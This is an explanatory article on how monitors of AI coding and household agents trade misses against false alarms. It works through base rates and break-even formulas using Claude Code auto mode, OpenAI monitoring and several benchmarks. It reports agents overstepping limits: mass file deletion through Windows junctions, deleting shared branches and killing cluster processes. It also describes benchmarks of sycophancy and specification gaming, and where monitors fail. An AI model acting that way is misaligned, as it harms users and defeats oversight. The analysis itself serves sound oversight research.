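# When a wrong detection is worse than no detection in AI oversight

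## What monitors do and how they go wrong

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and stepping in when something is wrong. When AI systems mostly answered questions, a person could read the answer and reject it. Many systems now act on their own. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that edits files, runs commands and sends data over the network from a programmer's computer, sometimes for hours. Few people will read every step of such a session, so developers give much of the checking to a monitor, which examines the system's inputs, outputs or actions and judges whether something is wrong. A monitor can be a model, a probe (a small classifier that reads another model's internal activity) or a fixed rule.

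A monitor gives each case a score, such as an estimated probability of harm. Software compares the score with a threshold that the developer chose beforehand, and raises an alarm if the score is higher. The alarm then triggers a response, which is the only step that affects what happens outside the monitoring system. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) describes a simple version in which a small language model estimated the probability that an agent would fail its task. If the estimate was above 0.6, the system either reversed the agent's last action or sent a warning message.

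*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more elaborate version in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check. A monitor checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer before they run. The monitor's first stage answers only "block" or "allow". It is prompted to err toward blocking, so the threshold depends partly on the prompt's wording. A second stage reasons at length about whatever the first stage flagged. If it also decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user to step in.

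Other monitors review what an agent has already done. The one in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues working, and responds to a detection by stopping the whole conversation. Stopping does not undo the agent's earlier actions, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume the conversation.

### One deletion, four outcomes

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent on a Windows computer to delete a folder of old exports, and the agent prepares a command that removes the folder and everything in it. In the ordinary case, the folder holds only old exports, so the command does what the programmer asked. If the monitor stays silent and lets the command run, that is a correct silence, and nobody notices that a check took place. If the monitor blocks the command, it has raised a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing is wrong.

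The folder might instead contain a junction, a Windows pointer that makes a second folder, say the programmer's photographs, appear to sit inside the first. A careless delete command will follow the junction and empty the second folder too, which the programmer didn't ask for. In this case, a monitor that stays silent produces a miss, a real problem that raises no alarm, while one that blocks the command produces a hit, or correct alarm. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported one such loss, which allegedly took Claude Code 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*.

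A monitor may block a deletion that the user requested, partly because requests are vague. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the monitor by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and a user's approval lifts a block only if it names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. A programmer who asks for a deletion by typing "clear out the old stuff" may therefore still be blocked. This strictness follows incidents like one in Anthropic's internal log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a code base). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.

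The same command can therefore be right in one case and wrong in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests monitors on this with 50 scenarios, each in four versions that differ in what the user has authorized. To tell the versions apart, a monitor needs to see what the user authorized. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared what three products give their monitors. The monitors in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' outputs. The monitor in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened outputs and can look things up. Anthropic deliberately leaves outputs out because they could include text from a hostile web page meant to sway the monitor.

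That choice hides the junction in the deletion case, because the junction would show up in a folder listing, which is an output. A monitor that reads only messages and commands can't distinguish the harmless deletion from the disastrous one, so it gives both the same score, and no threshold can get both right. If the score is 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 blocks both deletions, which makes one correct alarm and one false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, which makes one correct silence and one miss.

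### Rates from a table of counts

Counting the four outcomes over many cases gives a monitor's error rates. Anthropic ran its two-stage monitor on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it missed 17%. The table applies these two rates to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 actions, assuming 100 are dangerous.

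| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 83 | 40 | 123 |
| Silence | 17 | 9,860 | 9,877 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that raise an alarm (here 83 of 100, or 83%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one (40 of 9,900, or 0.4%). The base rate is the share of all checked cases that are real problems (100 of 10,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of alarms that are right (83 of 123, or 67%).

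Precision matters most to whoever has to act on an alarm, and it can be low even when the false-alarm rate is tiny. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous. Because dangerous actions are now rarer, the same monitor produces about 8 hits but still about 40 false alarms, so its precision drops to 17% and five alarms in six are wrong.

Real problems may be very rare in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in five months of monitoring tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, OpenAI found about 1,000 conversations that triggered moderate-severity alarms and none that triggered the highest level. Staff had staged many of the 1,000 to test the system. This count is not a base rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses, but it is weak evidence that such a monitor has few real problems to find.

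A monitor's hit rate also depends on which problems people test it on. Anthropic's two-stage monitor caught 83% of the real oversteps but 94% of artificial attempts to smuggle data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later study in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%. The 83% is the least precise of the three figures because the sample had only 52 actions, so each one moves the rate by about two points.

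Lowering a threshold can only add alarms, both correct and false, and raising it can only remove them. For a given set of scores, a developer can therefore reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The two stages of Anthropic's monitor illustrate this tradeoff, although the second stage also reasons more carefully, so the threshold isn't the only difference. The first stage alone, which is instructed to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of the real oversteps but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In the imagined batch of 10,000, that comes to 7 misses and about 840 false alarms, compared with 17 and 40 for both stages together, and precision would be 10% instead of 67%. Whether 800 fewer false alarms are worth 10 more misses depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

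### A real fault taken for another

The table sorts alarms only by whether something was wrong. An alarm that detects a real problem but misidentifies it counts as a hit, even though it prompts the remedy for a different problem. This is a misidentification, and there is a well-documented case in aviation.

*Boeing 737-400*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes what happened after a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland airliner climbing out of London in January 1989. The aircraft shook and smoke reached the flight deck. The vibration gauge for the left engine stood at its maximum while the right one showed less than one unit, but the crew concluded that the right engine had failed. They throttled it back and, about two minutes after the blade broke, shut it down. The smoke cleared, which the captain took as confirmation of their diagnosis.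 The damaged left engine kept the aircraft flying until 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, where it lost thrust, and the crew could not restart the healthy engine in time. Forty-seven of the 126 people on board died.

According to the FAA, the broken blade did not threaten the aircraft's structure or control, and the failure should not have led to a catastrophe. The crew had detected a real fault. If they had left both engines running, the sound one would still have been working when the damaged one failed.

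The same study mentions another crash, this one after a false alarm. In 1994 the captain of a Jetstream 3100 approaching Raleigh-Durham, in North Carolina, mistook a momentary indication for an engine failure and did not follow the approved procedures. The two mistakes need different fixes. Better detection of whether anything was wrong would have helped the Jetstream's captain but not the crew of the 737, who already knew there was a problem and needed to know which engine had it.

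Monitors of coding agents have a milder form of the 737's problem. An agent's run can fail because the task is too hard for most models, because the model is weak, or because one attempt went wrong where another would have succeeded. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) matches each cause to a remedy: stop or bring in a person if the task is too hard, switch to a stronger model if the model is weak, and retry only if the attempt went wrong. The paper then uses 3,492 runs by seven models on a standard set of programming problems to test whether monitors that predict failure during a run can tell these causes apart.

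Given one failed and one successful run, the monitors scored the failed run higher about 62% of the time. A score based only on how often other models had failed the same problem did so 92% of the time. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's identity, the monitors' scores did not measurably improve the prediction of failure. The monitors mostly flag hard problems, where a retry seldom works. Consistent with this, an earlier system that restarted the agent after each alarm raised its success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The evidence comes mainly from one benchmark and from fairly simple monitors, so better monitors may do more. Shi and Assunção propose judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, a test that applies to any monitor.

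### When the response does more damage than the silence

False alarms and misidentifications are both wrong detections. A wrong detection is worse than none when the response to it does more damage than leaving the case alone would have. The no-monitor baseline for this comparison is how the same system would have done on the same tasks without a monitor.

A false alarm is worse than no detection whenever the response does harm or wastes resources, because leaving a harmless case alone does neither. A misidentification is worse only if the response adds to the harm from the real fault, which would have continued without any detection. Shutting down the wrong engine added to that harm. Retrying a coding task that was going to fail anyway probably adds nothing except wasted computation.

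So the harm depends on the response as much as on the monitor. With the false alarm about the folder of old exports, an agent under auto mode gets a refusal with a reason and tries again. Anthropic counts the loss as a single retry, but says the same 0.4% rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming they occurred independently. OpenAI's monitor does stop the conversation, and the company's guidance is that a flag means the agent's actions need review, not that the agent disobeyed.

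An accurate monitor can still do harm. The monitor that Vasudev and colleagues tested ranked failing runs above successful ones about 94% of the time, yet acting on its alarms cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points. Over many cases, a monitor helps only if the benefit of its correct alarms exceeds the damage from its wrong ones, a balance that the break-even precision expresses as a formula.

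Missed detections are still dangerous. Anthropic reports that in one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran. If the flag had been wrong, the only consequence would have been a retry.

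The harm from a miss also depends on what the monitor replaced. Anthropic calls a monitor that misses 17% of real oversteps a substantial improvement for users who had switched off every permission check, and the oversteps it misses would have gone through without it too. The company concedes that the same monitor is arguably a step back for a user who used to read and approve every action with care, because it lets through some actions that this user would have stopped.

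## When acting on an alarm does more harm than having no monitor

Take a single alarm, and suppose that a share q of alarms like it are right. Let b be the gain when the response meets a real problem, and h the harm when it meets none. Both are differences from leaving the case alone: b is the damage that the response prevents, and h is the lost work, delay or disruption that it causes. On average, acting gains qb and costs (1 − q)h, so it pays when

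qb > (1 − q)h, or equivalently q > h/(b + h).

Acting on alarms does more good than harm only if the fraction of alarms that are right exceeds the break-even precision, which is the harm from a wrong response divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a right response. If the harm equals the benefit, more than half of the alarms must be right. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, more than one in eleven must be right, and if it is ten times the benefit, more than ten in eleven must be.

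Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. In *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) start with a separate value for each of the four outcomes of a test. They define b as the value of treating a sick patient minus the value of leaving that patient untreated, so b already includes the harm of a miss. The worse an untreated problem would get, the larger b is and the lower the precision needed to justify acting.

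The gain also depends on how well the response works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a preventive drug that causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only people with a risk above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Similarly, a retry that fails again has no benefit, so b is zero or less however accurate the alarm is. Experiments are needed to measure how often a response rescues a failing run and how often it ruins a good one.

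A developer deciding whether to install a monitor needs the balance over all cases, including the silent ones. Let π be the base rate, t the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. A share πt of all cases are real problems that raise an alarm, and each gains b. A share (1 − π)f are harmless cases that raise one anyway, and each costs h. If silence changes nothing, the monitor's average value per case is

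V = πtb − (1 − π)fh.

Having no monitor gives V = 0, so a negative V means the system would have done better without one. V is positive when precision exceeds h/(b + h), the same condition as before. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a similar objective but also subtracts the cost of running the monitor, which slightly raises the required precision.

### One monitor at three base rates

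Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases. The table shows the formula's results for this monitor at three base rates.

| Base rate | Correct alarms per 10,000 cases | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Precision | Largest h at which the monitor still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 0.09b |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 0.9b |
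| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 10b |

If one case in ten is a real problem, the monitor helps even when a false alarm does nearly ten times as much harm as a correct alarm does good. If only one case in a thousand is a real problem, the monitor does net harm once the harm from a false alarm exceeds about an eleventh of the good from a correct one.

Computer security faced this problem long before there were AI agents to monitor. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that logged 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two out of three alarms would be real. At a seemingly low false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. One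 security officer could in principle investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that with so many false alarms, nobody would care when one went off.

The fallacy in Axelsson's title is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the danger is. His remedy is to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real intrusions instead of the much larger number of harmless events. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined office, though a few came close to what it needed. He acknowledged that his base rate was a guess. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how, when the base rate is low, acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

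Recent tests of agent monitors show the same sensitivity. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on agents that go rogue, and 8.1% of its test cases were rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. This gives a precision of 60%, so acting on its alarms does more good than harm if h is less than 1.5b. A rule-based monitor caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 9%, barely better than picking cases at random. The 8.1% base rate is also generous. If one case in a thousand were rogue, the language model's precision would fall below 2%.

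### Comparing a test with treating nobody

The rule is hard to apply because people seldom know b and h. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a practical way around this in medicine, judging diagnostic tests and prediction models by the consequences of using them.

The method begins with a question that a patient or doctor can answer: how high would the risk of disease have to be before you chose treatment? The answer reveals the ratio of harms. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. That example comes from Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. If p is the lowest risk at which the person would choose treatment, the test's net benefit is

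(true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) / number of patients.

This is V divided by b, with p/(1 − p) standing for h/b. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the sum of profits and losses to Peirce, and adds that in most applications nobody can measure either. Analysts therefore plot the net benefit over the whole range of p that reasonable people might choose. They compare this curve with two policies that need no test, treating nobody and treating everybody. Treating nobody always scores zero, as does having no monitor. Treating everybody corresponds to blocking every action.

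An example in the 2019 guide shows that a test can miss most cancers and still be better than no test. In a group where 10% of men have high-grade prostate cancer, the test catches only 40% of cases and gives a false positive in 10% of the men without it. Testing 100 men therefore finds 4 cancers and causes 9 unnecessary biopsies. For someone whose limit is 10%, meaning the lowest cancer risk at which he would accept a biopsy, nine unnecessary biopsies weigh as much as one cancer found, so the net benefit is 4 − 1 = 3 cancers per 100 men. At a limit of 20%, the net benefit is 1.75. It reaches zero at 31%, which is the test's precision (4 of its 13 positive results are correct), so the test is better than no test for anyone with a lower limit. A very worried patient, with a limit below about 7%, would do better still to skip the test and have the biopsy.

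With real data, the curve can show whether a model is worth using even when people disagree about how to weigh its errors. Among 740 men recommended for biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer, using a statistical model to decide whom to biopsy did better than biopsying everybody at limits above about 10%, and better than biopsying nobody at limits up to about 90%. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues thought that most men's limits would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was worth using at any limit in that range. Developers could draw the same curve for a monitor and would need only a plausible range for h/b. That range is very different for an alarm that triggers a one-step retry than for one that ends the session.

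### Right two times in three, and still harmful

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis et al., 2026) applied a break-even rule of this kind to simulated robot arms. The arms ran on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system stopped the attempt, reset the scene and started again. Every failure was a timeout at 220 steps, so a correct alarm saved only the steps that remained. A false alarm stopped an attempt that would have succeeded, and the arm had to start again after a reset.

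The team counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. One of their monitors raised an alarm when the arm had been still for too long. It caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133, so a correct alarm saved an average of 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The formula gives a break-even precision of 93% for these figures. The robot failed in 13.7% of its attempts and the false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the monitor's actual precision was about 66%. Acting on its alarms used the equivalent of 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

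Better detection alone could not have made the reset worthwhile. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have done more harm than good unless its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, yet in none of 15 comparisons did a monitor demonstrably beat never intervening. Replacing the reset with a short scripted recovery, a gentler response, cut the excess harm by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no demonstrable gain. Results also improved when failure was common, and one monitor did beat never intervening on a deliberately weakened robot that failed in 34% of attempts.

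The weight given to a reset is an assumption, but the conclusion about the stopped-arm monitor held when the team weighted a successful attempt at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. A more serious limitation is that nothing in the simulation could break. A real arm can drop a glass or crush a part, which would make b much larger and raise the tolerable false-alarm rate.

A guarantee about false alarms is not enough to show that a monitor helps. *Learn then Bet* (2026) provides such guarantees for interventions on agents, but does not cover how an intervention affects the rest of the run, which it leaves to each application.

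### The price of the wrong remedy

So far every hit has gained b, which a misidentification does not. Let m be the share of hits that name the wrong problem, and w the harm that the wrong remedy adds to the untreated fault. The value per case becomes

V = πt[(1 − m)b − mw] − (1 − π)fh.

The bracket turns negative when m exceeds b/(b + w), and the monitor then does net harm even if it never raises a false alarm. For the crew of the 737, w was enormous, but it is close to zero for a coding agent that retries a hopeless task. The agent mainly loses the b it would have gained from a better diagnosis.

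At a base rate of 1 in 10, acting on alarms from the monitor in the table does more harm than having no monitor only if h exceeds 10b. If 30% of the monitor's hits identify the wrong problem, that limit drops to 7b when the wrong remedy has no effect, and to 4b when it does as much harm as the right remedy does good.

When there are many kinds of problem, a single m and w are too coarse, because mistaking an attack for a slip does different harm from mistaking a slip for an attack. Axelsson conceded that his calculation treated all intrusions as one kind. Quintana and colleagues address a medical version of this problem, grading how dehydrated a patient is. They split the grading into yes-or-no questions, calculate the net benefit for each, and average the results, weighted by clinical importance. A developer could use the same method but would have to choose the weights.

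### Many checks in one run

A monitor that checks every action has many chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless run. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per check, that chance is 10% after 10 checks, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. At 5% per check, Gao calculates that it reaches 40% after 10 checks.

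Real checks are rarely independent. One harmless oddity in a project, such as a script with an alarming name, may set off the monitor every time the agent touches it, while ordinary projects set off nothing. Gao shows that without independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks lies between p and np, where p is the chance for a single check. For 100 checks at 1%, the range is 1% to 100%, so finding out how many runs will have a false alarm requires counting runs, however much data there is on single checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk over whole runs, as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

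If a false alarm only triggers a retry, 100 checks with a 1% false-alarm rate cause one retry per run on average. If the first alarm ends the run, h is the value of the whole run, and the rates in the formula must be per run. Suppose one run in ten contains a real problem and the monitor always catches it. With one check per run and a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor helps for any h up to 11b. With 100 independent checks, 63% of harmless runs end early, precision falls to 15%, and the monitor does net harm once h exceeds about 0.18b. To end only one harmless run in a hundred early, the false-alarm rate per check would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

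### Error rates in tests of language models

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models acting as monitors miss misbehavior and how often they raise false alarms. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same task, but only one contains misbehavior, so a monitor cannot do well by reacting to the topic.

The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

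- Safety and permission violations include compliance with harmful requests and code with security holes.
- Sycophancy and bias cases start from a question that a model answered correctly. The team added a misleading hint, such as a user's confident assertion of a wrong answer, and kept the case if the model switched to that answer.
- Specification gaming means appearing to succeed while defeating the purpose of the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how someone will grade it. The team planted such loopholes in the prompts, and kept a response only if two reviewers agreed that it was gaming and not a plain mistake.

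Across 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. The same trade-off appeared within a single model when Yang and colleagues varied whether the prompt asked for only a verdict or for a verdict backed by quotations from the response.

| Monitor | Misses, bare verdict | False alarms, bare verdict | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
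|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence made three of the four models more suspicious, perhaps because a model told to find incriminating quotations tends to find some. Qwen3-14B had fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so the trade-off between the two does not always occur. Training did not remove the trade-off either. After training on insecure code, a small model's misses on insecure code fell from 59% to zero with only 3% false alarms, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy questions instead cut misses almost everywhere but raised false alarms to between 64% and 93%.

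Half of the benchmark's cases are misbehaviour, so precision is higher there than it would be where misbehaviour is rarer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bare verdicts would have a precision of 70% on the benchmark, but only 2.3% if 1 case in 100 were misbehaviour. At that rate, the monitor would do net harm once a false alarm did more than about a fortieth as much harm as a correct alarm does good. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because many of the harmless responses answer prompts that contain a lure, which makes them look more suspicious than everyday traffic, and because the models were cheap ones that newer models have since surpassed. A monitor built for one job can do far better, as Anthropic's did with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on its employees' real sessions.

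Newer models are not necessarily better, though. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) had recent models judge whether the user needed to hear about an agent's conduct. GPT-5.6 Luna raised needless alerts on 22% to 88% of the harmless samples, depending on the benchmark and how it received the evidence. GLM-5.3 did so on 12% to 36%.

By the same formula, making a monitor flag more items is worthwhile only if the extra hits, weighted by π and b, outweigh the extra false alarms, weighted by 1 − π and h. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures this trade-off for language models that audit other models' work. Giving the auditor a detailed trace of how the work was done cut its miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised its false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the auditor would miss 7 fewer flawed items and raise 105 more false alarms, so the trace is worthwhile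 only if a miss does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If 1% of the items were flawed, the ratio would have to be about 1,500.

### What zero false alarms in fifty tests can establish

All of these calculations need a value for f, and small tests cannot estimate it precisely. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* used 50 harmless samples per benchmark. GLM-5.3's best result, 6 false alarms in 50, is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 24%. At a base rate of 1 in 100, precision would be several times as high at the low end of that range as at the high end.

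Even if a test on n harmless cases produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" to researchers who might otherwise call a drug safe because no patient in the trial was harmed. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Fifty harmless cases without a false alarm leave open a rate of nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1%, the figure in the table of base rates, takes about 300 such cases, and showing that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000 per check, which a long run might need, takes about 30,000.

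By the same arithmetic, setting a threshold that certifiably keeps false alarms below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and 10% takes 29. In one of Gao's four settings, where agents worked in a web-based business application, only 23 were available, so the procedure could not set any threshold. There were no false alarms as a result, but Gao did not count this as a success. Even with enough cases, a threshold can still fail if those cases differ from the ones the monitor is later used on. In another setting, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new tasks.

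### When silence is not neutral

The formula for V gives silence a value of zero. This is slightly too low for a correct silence, because a person who no longer has to read every harmless command saves time. Zero is right for a miss only if the problem would have gone just as far without a monitor.

That assumption fails when people rely on the monitor. There is evidence from radiology, where software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms for years. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe an over-reliance effect, in which readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the software fails. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, readers often missed cancers both when the software marked the wrong place and when it marked nothing. Showing the marks automatically, rather than only on request, cut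 overall misses from 32% to 26% but raised false alarms from 17% to 30%. Those figures compare two ways of showing the marks, so they don't measure how much harm the software does when it marks nothing, compared with having no software.

To include reliance, let c be the extra harm of a miss compared with having no monitor:

V = πtb − (1 − π)fh − π(1 − t)c.

Suppose that a person who reads every command would stop a share r of the real problems, but stops reading once there is a monitor. Let B be the harm of a problem that nobody stops. A hit then reduces harm by only (1 − r)B on average, because the reader might have caught the problem anyway, and a miss increases it by rB. If we ignore the reader's own false alarms, the formula becomes V = π(t − r)B − (1 − π)fh. The monitor helps only if it catches more problems than the reader did. A user who used to catch 90% of problems would be worse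 off relying on a monitor that catches 83%, the hit rate of Anthropic's two-stage monitor, even if it raised no false alarms.

Experience will not easily correct reliance on a monitor's silence. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, silence is right 99.9% of the time even if the monitor catches nothing. Axelsson noticed this counterpart to the base-rate problem in intrusion detection. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means there was no intrusion, however poor the detector.

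When damage grows unseen, the gain b in the formula is the damage still to come when the alarm sounds. A miss is still no worse than having no monitor, since the damage would have grown anyway, but leaving the case alone now lets the damage continue. If the files were lost at a steady pace, an alarm after ten seconds would have saved about 43,000 of the 48,000 reportedly lost in 103 seconds, and an alarm after 100 seconds would have saved about 1,400.

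Fast-growing damage can justify acting on a weak alarm. Suppose that 30% of alarms are right, and that waiting ten seconds for more evidence would raise that to 60% by ruling out false alarms without losing any real ones. For every ten original alarms, waiting would prevent five false responses but let three real problems run ten seconds longer. Waiting is better only if a false response does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a real problem does in those ten seconds. Delay can also remove the chance of repair. In one group of 66 robot failures, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found only 14 with any point from which simply carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. The last such point typically came at step 44, long before the stopped-arm monitor's average alarm at step 133.

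When a miss would be catastrophic, b is very large and the break-even precision is very low. The monitor in the table has a precision of 8% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, so acting on its alarms does more good than harm once b exceeds 11h. For safeguards against help with biological weapons, a miss could kill many people while a false alarm means a refused question, so acting on alarms may be justified even if only one in thousands is right.

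If b is large enough, stopping everything becomes a better policy than using a monitor, just as the most worried patients do best to skip the test. Stopping everything catches the 10% of real problems that this monitor misses, but it also stops the 99% of harmless cases that the monitor lets through. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that trade is worthwhile once b exceeds about 9,900h, so the monitor is the best of the three policies only when b is between 11h and 9,900h. If real problems are one in a million, both limits are about a thousand times higher. The choice between ignoring an alarm, acting on it and shutting the system down can therefore depend on b and π, which are both guesses for a catastrophe that has never happened.

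## Experiments on interrupting AI agents

Developers can measure how a monitor affects everyday failures, unlike catastrophes, by running the same tasks with and without it. Vasudev and colleagues did this with agents that answer questions and do chores in a simulated house. Their monitor, which they call a critic, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the agents it checks. They trained it on steps from earlier runs, each labeled with whether the run succeeded, and then tested it on tasks not used in training.

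On those tasks the monitor had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, meaning it ranked a failing run above a successful one about 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not depend on the alarm threshold or on what happens after an alarm.

An alarm at the 0.6 threshold either rolled back the agent's last action so the agent could try again, or warned it to reconsider. Each run allowed 15 actions and three interruptions. The team tested both responses with the monitor's raw scores and with scores corrected for overconfidence by temperature scaling, for four versions in all.

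The agents ran on three language models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and attempted tasks from three benchmarks. These were 100 HotPotQA questions that require combining facts from several documents, 30 GAIA tasks for a general assistant with web access and other tools, and 202 ALFWorld household chores in a text simulation.

### Runs rescued and runs ruined

Suppose an agent working alone fails F of N tasks and succeeds at the other S. With the monitor switched on, C of the F failures become successes (recoveries), and B of the S successes become failures (disruptions). Define the baseline failure rate p = F/N, the recovery rate r = C/F and the disruption rate d = B/S. The success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Because C/N equals p·r and B/N equals (1 − p)·d,

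change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r + p·d > d, so interrupting helps only if

p > p\* = d/(r + d).

This is the break-even rule again, with r as the benefit and d as the harm. If we count only tasks on which the monitor raised an alarm, p is its precision and p\* is the break-even precision.

Vasudev and colleagues first tried the formula in a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B. The agent alone failed 89% of the time. Interrupting it rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, so p\* was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is higher than 82%, the rule predicted a gain, which is 4.7 points by the formula.

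So far this only restates the result, because r and d came from the same runs as the gain. The percentages are consistent with 150 runs (each task three times) in which the agent alone succeeded only 16 times and interruption turned nine of those successes into failures. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

The full set of 202 tasks was the real test. The agent alone failed 94% of the time there, so if the pilot's r and d had held, interrupting would have gained about 8 points. Rollback with raw scores gained 2.1 points. The best version, a warning with raw scores, gained 2.8, which amounts to 52 successes in 606 runs instead of 35. The pilot therefore got the direction right but greatly overstated the size. (The paper also quotes the 4.7-point gain when it discusses the full evaluation, but that figure belongs to the pilot.)

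### A collapse, a tie and a small gain

The table shows the success rates for all nine pairs of agent and benchmark. The last column gives the lowest and highest results among the four versions of the monitor.

| Benchmark | Agent | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
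| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

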